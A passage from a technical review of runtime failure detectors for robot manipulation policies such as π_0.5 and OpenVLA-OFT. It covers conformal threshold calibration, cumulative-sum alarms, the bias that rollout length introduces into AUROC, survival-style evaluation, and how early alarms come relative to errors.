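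### Constant thresholds, bands and cumulative sums

A constant threshold is simple, but it does not adjust for normal changes in the score during a task. Suppose successful rollouts have an average score of about 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 while the hand approaches a cup, and about 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5 during the grasp. A constant threshold must be high enough to avoid frequent false alarms during the grasp, so it might be 4. A score of 2 during the approach would then cause no alarm, although it is ten standard deviations above the average for that phase.

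Functional conformal prediction replaces the constant with a band that varies over time. Xu and colleagues used it in FAIL-Detect, and *SAFE* followed their design. *Foresight* (2026) gives the formulas for one version. With $\mu_t$ as the average score of the successful rollouts at step $t$ and $\sigma_t$ as a measure of their spread, each calibration rollout $i$ is reduced to its largest normalised deviation:

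$$R_i=\max_t\frac{s_t^{(i)}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},\qquad \delta_t=\mu_t+\hat q\,\sigma_t$$

Here $\hat q$ is the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of the values $R_i$, and $\delta_t$ is the threshold. With $\hat q=2$, the thresholds in the cup example would be 1.2 during the approach and 4 during the grasp, so the monitor would flag the unusual approach. Römer, Kobras and colleagues describe the constant threshold as conservative for this reason.

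The band needs more data for an exact bound. If the same rollouts are used to compute $\mu_t$, $\sigma_t$ and $\hat q$, those rollouts lie closer to their own average than a new rollout would, so the band is slightly too narrow. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* uses two separate calibration sets and drops the most extreme rollouts from one of them before setting the width. However, splitting 20 successful rollouts equally leaves only ten for the quantile, which is too few for a 5% target.

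Lee and Har chose a constant threshold because a changed scene can alter the robot's speed. If the robot slows down, a time-varying band would compare its scores during the approach with scores that are normal during a grasp.

Rao and colleagues use a cumulative sum, which reacts to lasting increases more than to brief spikes. The sum $G$ starts at zero, and each new score $z_t$ changes it to

$$G_t=\max\left(G_{t-1}+(z_t-\bar z)-\tfrac{1}{4}\sigma,\;0\right)$$

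where $\bar z$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the calibration rollouts. The sum grows only while the score is clearly above average and otherwise falls back towards zero. The table shows two sequences with $\bar z=1$ and $\sigma=0.4$.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a brief spike | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Its cumulative sum | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
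| Score with a lasting increase | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Its cumulative sum | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

An alarm threshold of 1.5 on the sum would detect only the lasting increase, while a constant threshold of 1.8 on the score itself would detect only the spike.

Rao and colleagues calibrate on the peak value of $G_t$ in each rollout, so the conformal formula applies as before. With 50 rollouts and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest peak. The expected false-alarm rate is then 5/51, or 9.8%. They measured a median rate of 9.7% across all detectors and simulated settings.

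The sum takes time to build up, so alarms can come late. In one rollout, a pitcher slipped from the gripper around the 21st query, and the alarm came several queries later. The rule also needs exceptions for normal changes that a band would allow for. On the real robot, the score at the second query exceeded the usual 99th percentile in 89% of successful rollouts, so the researchers left out the first three queries.

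### Why bands weaken late in long tasks

Successful rollouts usually end well before the time limit, while failures run up to it. Researchers therefore calculate the band over the full limit by repeating each shorter rollout's last score. After the longest successful calibration rollout ends, the band is based only on these repeated scores, and Rao and colleagues argue that it no longer reflects how scores behave in a running task.

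With π_0.5 on LIBERO, successful rollouts lasted 15.5 queries on average, and failures ran for 28, 30 or 52 queries, depending on the suite. The longest of 50 calibration successes lasted about 38 or 39 queries, and 53% of failures ran longer than that. Across eight combinations of policy and benchmark, between 26% and 55% of failures outlasted the longest calibration success.

Rao and colleagues also conclude that exchangeability fails in this late period. That is true for failed rollouts, but the bound on false alarms never covered them. If the time limit is fixed in advance, repeating the last score treats old and new successful rollouts alike, so the bound still holds. Repeating the score does worsen the detection of late failures, but it is unclear by how much because every detector in the experiment used the cumulative sum.

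In the late period, a monitor could use elapsed time alone and raise an alarm once a run outlasts all 50 calibration successes. By the same ranking argument, a new success has at most a 1 in 51 chance of triggering this alarm. However, the alarm comes too late to prevent most failures.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits false alarms in successful rollouts like those used for calibration, but it doesn't limit missed failures. Even a random score would satisfy it, though that score would detect failures at only about the same rate as it raised false alarms. In experiments by Rao and colleagues with a 10% false-alarm target, STAC detected 90% of π_0.5's failures on LIBERO but 6% in RoboCasa's simulated kitchens. In RoboCasa, the policy executed each action chunk in full, so STAC had no overlapping actions to compare.

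The bound also does not give the probability that an alarm is correct. *SAFE* and *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* both describe a score above the band as a failure with "nominal confidence" of $1-\alpha$, which is easily misread as that probability. On LIBERO, π_0.5 succeeded in 96.3% of rollouts, and accel, which measures how much the generation path bends, detected 85% of the failures. At a false-alarm rate of 9.7%, 1,000 rollouts would produce about 31 correct alarms and 93 false ones. Only about a quarter of the alarms would therefore be correct, despite a nominal confidence of 90%.

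When calibration combines several tasks, the limit on the false-alarm rate applies to the average across those tasks. Lee and Har combined five successful runs from each of ten tasks, so an average false-alarm rate of 5% could mean 50% on one task and none on the other nine. Römer and colleagues set a separate threshold for each task, which avoids this problem but requires enough successful runs of every task.

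### Measured failures of exchangeability

The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, which is when a monitor is most useful. *SAFE* calibrated its band on seen tasks and applied it to unseen ones. In one run, the share of successful rollouts that raised no alarm fell below the target on three of five benchmarks, and none of the baselines met the target on all five. *SAFE* also used the calibration rollouts to choose the detector's settings, which may have made the thresholds slightly too low.

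Li and colleagues tested whether a threshold for OpenVLA-OFT carries over between task suites. They scored each query by how much the policy's actions disagreed across paraphrased instructions, and set the threshold so that at most 10% of individual queries, rather than whole rollouts, would exceed it. When they calibrated on one LIBERO suite and tested on another, 39% of queries exceeded the threshold, and half of all rollouts had enough high scores in a row to trigger a request for help. The median disagreement was 0.023 on LIBERO-Spatial and 0.012 on LIBERO-Object, so a threshold that suited LIBERO-Object was far too low for LIBERO-Spatial.

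Calibrating on some tasks of a suite and testing on others reduced the rate to 15.6% for the ordinary policy, but the rate was 33.3% for a controller that queried the policy more often when disagreement was high. The increase appeared within every task, so a different mix of tasks can't explain it. Extra queries can raise the share of high scores even if the robot moves in the same way. Suppose disagreement is high in 10% of a rollout's eight-action stretches. With one query per stretch, 10% of the scores are high. If the controller queries before every action in the high-disagreement stretches, 47% are high.

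Li and colleagues therefore claim the guarantee only for a monitor that runs on a fixed schedule and doesn't affect the robot's actions. Even this claim seems too strong for new tasks, since the ordinary policy also used a fixed schedule and exceeded the 10% limit. Calibrating on whole rollouts avoids the effect of extra queries if the monitor does nothing before its first alarm.

### Proposed repairs

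The most direct fix is to recalibrate with successful runs from the new conditions, as Xu and colleagues tried. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* also recommends adaptive calibration or new thresholds for long deployments, because hardware wear and sensor drift gradually change the scores. Each new threshold needs enough new successful runs, which may be hard to collect if the policy often fails in the new conditions.

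*SAFECAST* (2026) addresses distribution shift by training and calibrating the detector with contrast sets, which are examples altered in small, deliberate ways. This can prepare the detector for the kinds of change in those sets, but the conformal bound would not extend to other changes.

Li and colleagues suggest two ways to calibrate the controller that changes its own query schedule, but they tested neither. The first is to calibrate on the controller's own rollouts, update the threshold, and repeat until the threshold stops changing. The second is to weight the calibration scores to match the conditions in use. Weighting requires an estimate of how much more common each kind of situation has become, and it cannot help with a scene that resembles none of the calibration rollouts.

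## How well do these scores anticipate failures?

Setting a threshold can limit false alarms, but it doesn't ensure that a score rises before the robot fails. Most tests of failure scores compare whole rollouts, which can make a score look more predictive than it is. Failed rollouts usually last longer than successful ones, and a longer rollout tends to have a higher maximum score even if the scores are random.

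### The effect of rollout length

Li and colleagues measured this effect for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial, where successful rollouts took a median of 13 queries and failed ones 28. If a monitor returned an independent random number at every query, one successful and one failed rollout of these lengths would contain 41 numbers, and the largest would be equally likely to be any of them. The failed rollout would therefore have the higher maximum with probability 28/41, so scoring rollouts by their maximum would give an AUROC of 0.68 from random numbers unrelated to failure. If the monitor added up positive random numbers instead, its AUROC would be close to 1.

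The researchers recorded 500 rollouts on the standard suite, of which 14 failed, and 500 with an extra mug in the scene, of which 51 failed. They computed four scores during each rollout without changing the robot's actions. The table gives each score's AUROC for whole rollouts and for the first five queries, which every rollout reached.

| Score | Standard suite, whole rollout | Standard suite, first five queries | Extra mug, first five queries |
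|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between paraphrases | 0.836 | 0.480 | 0.600 |
| Disagreement between altered images | 0.959 | 0.444 | 0.512 |
| Disagreement under activation noise | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.509 |
| Change from the previous chunk | 1.000 | 0.629 | 0.524 |

The number of queries alone also had an AUROC of 1.000 on whole rollouts of the standard suite. Within the first five queries, no score was distinguishable from chance on that suite, although 14 failures are too few to rule out a moderate signal.

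The table does not prove Li and colleagues' claim, though it may be true, that a whole-rollout score can separate successes from failures almost perfectly while carrying no information about the quantity it is meant to measure. Late in a failed rollout, the robot may have already dropped the bowl, in which case a high score would be correct. The first five queries cover only 40 actions, and many failures may not have begun by then. These scores still need a stricter test than separating whole rollouts, because a step counter does that at least as well.

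### Comparing only rollouts that are still running

Li and colleagues borrowed such a test from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. At each query $t$, they compared only the rollouts still running, called the risk set, so all of them had lasted equally long. They used only the scores observed up to that point.

For example, suppose five rollouts are still running at query 10. Three will fail, and their highest scores so far are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Two will succeed, with 0.4 and 0.8. The failing rollout has the higher score in four of the six failure-success pairs, so the AUROC at query 10 is 0.67. A rollout that succeeded at query 9 doesn't count because it is no longer running.

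In the scenes with the extra mug, only disagreement between paraphrases predicted failure better than chance over the first seven queries, with AUROCs of 0.598 to 0.620. The other scores became informative at about query 8. By about query 12, activation noise and the change from the previous chunk had higher AUROCs than paraphrase disagreement, at 0.70 to 0.79. On the standard suite, half of the successful rollouts had finished by query 13, so these scores became useful around when the robot would normally finish.

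Even the early signal is too weak to use as an alarm. A threshold on paraphrase disagreement that catches 80% of failures within the first five queries would also flag 67.5% of successes, compared with 80% for a random score.

The later AUROCs cover only the 85 to 175 of the 500 rollouts that were in the late risk sets. Failures run to the time limit, so these sets should include nearly all 51 failures and about 34 to 124 successes, most of them slow. A score could do worse on this group than on all rollouts because slow successes may resemble failures. Even so, a monitor at query 12 only needs to tell failures from successes among robots that haven't finished.

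The study used one policy checkpoint and one kind of changed scene. It did not correct its confidence intervals for testing four scores at seven queries, so the advantage it found for paraphrases needs to be replicated. It also did not test *SAFE*, STAC or token entropy. Its activation-noise score only approximates the weight noise used in PFD.

### Which published results does this affect?

PFD's AUROC values are the most exposed to the effect of rollout length, because Lee and Har score each rollout by its highest five-query average, and a longer rollout has more chances to produce a high one. The result closest to Li and colleagues' experiment is PFD's AUROC of 0.958 for OpenVLA-OFT on the unmodified LIBERO-10 tasks. But a long rollout does not guarantee a high score. When Lee and Har moved the objects in the Object suite, the AUROCs for ACE and ordinary action sampling fell below chance,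 although both methods used the same kind of maximum. A robot that freezes or repeats a practised movement can have low scores for the rest of a long rollout.

A bias shared by all the methods can still change their ranking. Disagreement between paraphrases was the weakest score on whole rollouts of the standard suite, but the only one above chance early in rollouts with the extra mug. PFD consistently outperformed sampling, which is good evidence that it better separates completed failures from successes. This is weaker evidence that PFD warns earlier, and Lee and Har found that sampling raised its alarms somewhat earlier on average.

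*SAFE* avoids this problem in its simulated AUROCs by cutting all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one. This matters especially for SAFE-MLP, whose score is a running sum and would otherwise tend to be higher for longer rollouts. In the real-robot examples, the researchers kept recording after the robot completed the task, which also reduces the difference in length between successful and failed rollouts.

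Balanced accuracy is less sensitive to rollout length than AUROC if the threshold comes from whole successful rollouts. If the random monitor had a constant threshold that 10% of 13-query successes crossed, a 28-query failure would cross it with probability $1-0.9^{28/13}$, or 20%, and the balanced accuracy would be only 0.55. Velocity-field disagreement (VFD) averaged 0.72 with a threshold set from the maxima of successful rollouts. Longer failures may have raised its balanced accuracy a little, but random crossings can't explain most of that result. A score that tends to rise with time in every rollout would gain more from longer failures.

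FIPER, which combines novelty with ACE, adds up scores only within a sliding window. Römer, Kobras and colleagues got their best results with a threshold that varies over time, so a normal rise in the score during the task is less likely to cross it. A longer rollout still has more chances to cross the threshold.

A monitor should also use elapsed time as evidence, because a robot that has taken twice as long as usual is probably failing. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, built a simple monitor for π_0.5 in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. It waits for at least 1.2 times the 75th-percentile duration of successful rollouts, then raises an alarm if the arm's motion has dropped sharply.

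On 400 rollouts, the clock-based monitor caught all 208 failures and wrongly flagged 18% of the successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.91. That is higher than the balanced accuracy reported for most uncertainty scores in their own tests. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result shows that high accuracy can be easy to reach if the alarm may come late. A score meant to anticipate failures should at least be more accurate than such a clock earlier in the rollout.

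### Nine settings under similar budgets

Rao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these scores. They tested π_0.5, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.7 and VLA-JEPA on LIBERO and RoboCasa, and π_0.5 on a real two-armed robot. In simulation, methods that need several samples used 32 per query, and detectors that learn from successes were given 32 successful rollouts. *SAFE* was given 16 successful and 16 failed rollouts. Every method used the same cumulative-sum rule with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

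The table gives the share of failures each method detected. The benchmark columns are averages over the four policies.

| Score | LIBERO | RoboCasa | Real robot | Average of nine settings | Lowest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accel | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Straightness | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| *SAFE* | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| ACE | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
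| STAC | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| FIPER | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Re-noising loss (Diff-DAgger) | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| logpZO | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| RND-OE | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Accel had the highest average and never fell below 0.40, even though it requires no extra samples or training. But its lead over *SAFE* comes entirely from the real robot. Over the eight simulated settings, *SAFE* averaged 0.67 and accel 0.66. On the real robot, *SAFE* was trained on only three successes and three failures, and its detection rate varied widely between repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

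The real failures were also unusual because an operator caused them by moving objects during the task, removing the target tray, covering a wrist camera or placing the supplies in unfamiliar positions. These disturbances were visible, which probably helps explain why the two novelty detectors did so much better on the real failures than in simulation. Accel's 0.94 therefore shows that it responds to disturbances, but not that it would anticipate a spontaneous slip.

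Rao and colleagues write that the cumulative sum "works with, rather than against the length asymmetry". This helps catch a robot that has been stuck for a long time, but the detection rates then partly measure how long a rollout lasts. The comparison doesn't control for length, so it can't show which score would do best among rollouts of equal length.

### Why the rankings change

STAC's detection rate depends heavily on how the policy runs. For π_0.5, STAC had the highest detection rate of all methods on LIBERO but the lowest on RoboCasa, where it had no overlapping chunks to compare. On the real robot, consecutive chunks overlapped by 11 steps, but STAC detected only 38% of failures, so overlap alone doesn't guarantee a high detection rate.

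Detection rates also depend on the policy and how it typically fails. For π_0.5 on RoboCasa, *SAFE* detected 83% of failures and the next best method, accel, detected 49%. For GR00T N1.7 on the same benchmark, *SAFE* detected only 23%, while ACE detected 62%. One possible reason is that a small set of recorded failures represents some policies' mistakes much better than others'. On LIBERO, where GR00T N1.7 was severely undertrained, accel detected only 53% of its failures. Rao and colleagues suspect that an undertrained velocity field bends irregularly everywhere, which would hide the extra bending before a failure.

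Calibration can remove an advantage that a method had in its original test. Under the shared cumulative-sum rule, FIPER lost its lead over ACE. Its detection rate was within 7 points of ACE's in every setting and slightly lower on average. The novelty part of FIPER seems to have added little here, possibly because it had less training data than in the original simulated tests. The different alarm rule may also have weakened it.

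Some differences are too small to interpret. For π_0.5 on LIBERO, each repeat tested only 58 failures, so a detection rate of 0.85 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Rao and colleagues report standard deviations of 1 to 3 points for accel in most settings, but these mainly reflect new draws of the calibration rollouts and do not include the larger uncertainty from testing a different set of failures.

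The studies also report different measures, which can rank methods differently even on identical rollouts. A detection rate at 10% false alarms is measured at one threshold, AUROC averages over all thresholds, and FIPER's balanced accuracy averages over a range of strict ones.

### Confident mistakes and small errors

In one RoboCasa rollout, π_0.5 was supposed to turn off a burner but turned on a different one. Accel stayed low throughout. Rao and colleagues conclude that the policy's vision-language backbone processed the instruction incorrectly and the policy then produced the wrong movement with confidence. They expect that sampling more actions would not have helped, because the other samples would probably have led to the same knob.

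A score computed by varying the backbone's weights might detect this mistake if the policy's understanding of the instruction is unstable, but would miss it if all the variants misread the instruction in the same way. *SAFE*'s result for π_0.5 on RoboCasa suggests that the policy's internal features can contain information about failure that the shape of its action path does not. However, the detector may instead have learned to recognise features that occur late in a task, since only failed rollouts last that long.

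Li and colleagues tested whether OpenVLA-OFT follows instructions by leaving each scene unchanged but giving the policy the instruction for a different task. The policy still completed the scene's usual task in 96% of rollouts on LIBERO-Object and 74% on LIBERO-Spatial, but never on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene. Those completions are failures for a user who wanted the new instruction followed. The researchers did not measure uncertainty in these rollouts, but most scores would probably not rise during such a well-practised movement.

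The other common type of missed failure in Rao and colleagues' experiments occurs in tasks that require precision, such as pressing a small button on a microwave or placing a lid on a blender. An error of a few millimetres can make the attempt fail, but the resulting change in accel is too small to distinguish from its normal variation. VFD had a similar problem with the Lego brick. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these failures but would also interrupt many successful attempts at less delicate tasks.

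### Alarms before a recovery

Many of accel's false alarms came from rollouts in which the robot ran into trouble but still completed the task. It needed several attempts to grasp a fallen object, or paused to find one that was out of sight. Rao and colleagues blame the simulator's success label, which only reflects the final state. They also found a few rollouts that RoboCasa recorded as failures even though the robot had completed the task.

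This argument is partly right. If a robot has a 50% chance of recovering from a bad grasp, an alarm at that moment is reasonable, yet half of these alarms will count as false. But an unnecessary interruption is just as disruptive to the person who has to respond, whether or not the robot struggled. An alarm that signals difficulty is useful for reviewing recorded rollouts, but a monitor that stops the robot has to predict whether the difficulty will last.

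Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier to separate alarms followed by recovery from the rest. Its AUROC was 0.83 and 0.73 on two tasks but close to 0.5, or chance, on the other two. It was also close to chance when they trained it on some tasks and tested it on others. Unreliable labels may be part of the problem, because each label came from a single continuation, and a robot that recovered once might have failed on another attempt from the same position.

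Replaying the situation gives a better label for whether the robot needed help. Sheng and colleagues returned the simulator to the moment of an alarm and let π_0.5 continue several times without help. They kept a rescue as training data only if the policy usually failed without help and the rescue worked at least once in three attempts. Of 175 rescues on three tasks, they rejected 88, all because the policy could recover without help. An alarm followed by a successful rescue is therefore weak evidence that the robot needed rescuing.

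### How predictable is a failure?

The same experiments show how much the outcome depends on chance. Sheng and colleagues ran π_0.5 three times from each starting scene on four tasks. The outcome differed among the three runs in 39% to 60% of scenes. The simulator was deterministic, and when the researchers fixed the noise that π_0.5 draws at each query, all three runs had the same outcome in each of 100 scenes. The differences therefore came entirely from that noise.

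The table also has results from comparing pairs of runs. Its last column is the share of the variance in outcomes that the starting scene explains. For runs that are independent given the scene, this share equals the success rate after a success minus the rate after a failure.

| Task | Success rate | Scenes where three runs disagreed | Failures that succeed on a rerun | Successes that fail on a rerun | Variance explained by the scene |
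|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 54.0% | 60% | 43.2% | 36.8% | 20% |
| Rotate a QR code | 60.8% | 51% | 43.3% | 27.9% | 29% |
| Place an object to the left of another | 38.3% | 39% | 20.8% | 33.6% | 46% |
| Place an object to the right of another | 34.0% | 43% | 21.5% | 41.8% | 37% |

On the hammer task, the robot has a 63.2% chance of succeeding in a scene where it succeeded once before, compared with 43.2% in a scene where it failed. The difference is only 20 points, so most of the variation in outcomes arises after the attempt begins. Even a monitor that knew the exact chance of success in every scene could not predict individual outcomes well from the first frame. Its AUROC would be about 0.76 if these chances follow a beta distribution, a standard model for varying probabilities.

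This limit applies only to the start of the rollout. As the robot moves, more of the noise has already taken effect, and the outcome becomes easier to predict. An AUROC of 0.6 at the first query may therefore be closer to the best possible result than it looks, but the same value after the robot has dropped an object would be poor.

How much chance affects the outcome also depends on the policy. Li and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT twice from each of the same 500 starting states, and the outcomes differed for only 4% of them. Its regression head uses no generation noise, and they attribute the remaining differences to rounding in computation. Part of the contrast comes from its higher success rate, since two runs of a policy that nearly always succeeds will usually agree. It would still be worth testing whether failures of regression policies are easier to predict from the first frame.

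### Before the error, after it, or before the time limit

An alarm that comes early in a long rollout may still come too late to warn of a failure. Suppose a robot drops a cup at query 20 and the rollout continues until query 50. The table compares three possible alarms.

| First alarm | Relative to the drop | Queries left before the limit | Credit for an early alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 16 | 4 queries before | 34 | 0.68 |
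| Query 24 | 4 queries after | 26 | 0.52 |
| Query 46 | 26 queries after | 4 | 0.08 |

Only the first alarm could have prevented the drop, but ordinary balanced accuracy counts all three as detected failures. The last column is based on timestep-wise accuracy, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues introduced to reward early alarms. Each detected failure earns one minus the alarm time as a fraction of the time limit, and this credit is then averaged with the share of successes that raised no alarm. The resulting scores differ clearly between the second and third alarms but hardly at all between the first and second.

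By this measure, FIPER averaged 0.65, ACE 0.63, logpZO 0.60 and STAC 0.57 in their experiments. A monitor that always raises an alarm at the first query or never raises one scores 0.5. All four methods did better than these trivial rules, but their scores don't show how many alarms came before the error.

Rao and colleagues measure lead time from the alarm to the end of the failed rollout. In simulation, accel and straightness typically raised alarms 17 to 34 queries before the end, with 46% to 65% of the maximum length remaining. Much of that time can come after the mistake, as it did in the rollout with the dropped pitcher.

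Lee and Har show three failures in which PFD's score crossed the threshold before the mistake, two in simulation and one on the real robot. Early warnings therefore do occur, but these examples don't show how often. On average, PFD's first alarm came 56% of the way through a detected failure. In Li and colleagues' rollouts, the median success was 13/28 (46%) as long as the median failure. The comparison is rough because the policies and scenes differ, but many of PFD's alarms may come when the elapsed time alone would already suggest failure.

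To tell whether an alarm came before an error, someone has to mark when the error happened. *SAFE* marks the moment when a person would say that the robot had failed or needed help. It concludes that its method can raise alarms early and "potentially before the failure happens". But it compares average alarm times with the marked times, and an average can be early even if many individual alarms are late. In several of the examples shown, the robot had already missed an insertion or a grasp before the alarm.

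Podolinsky and colleagues ran the strictest test, giving no credit for alarms raised after the marked mistake. On unseen tasks with a real robot, their detector and SAFE-LSTM both did only slightly better than random alarms. The trained detectors thus anticipated few of these failures at acceptable false-alarm rates. No published test applies this rule to PFD, VFD or accel.

A late alarm can still be useful if the robot can undo the mistake. In Sheng and colleagues' hammer task, using a timer to trigger a short scripted movement back to an earlier arm position raised the success rate by 15.3 percentage points, and a learned correction raised it by 13.5. The robot succeeded with the learned correction in 63.5% of the scenes where it had previously failed, but it would have succeeded in 43.2% of them on a plain rerun. Neither response produced a detectable gain on the other three tasks. The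 scripted movement may have done harm when the robot had to place one object to the left of another. Among attempts that had originally succeeded, the share that failed was 12.6 percentage points higher with the scripted movement than with a rerun.
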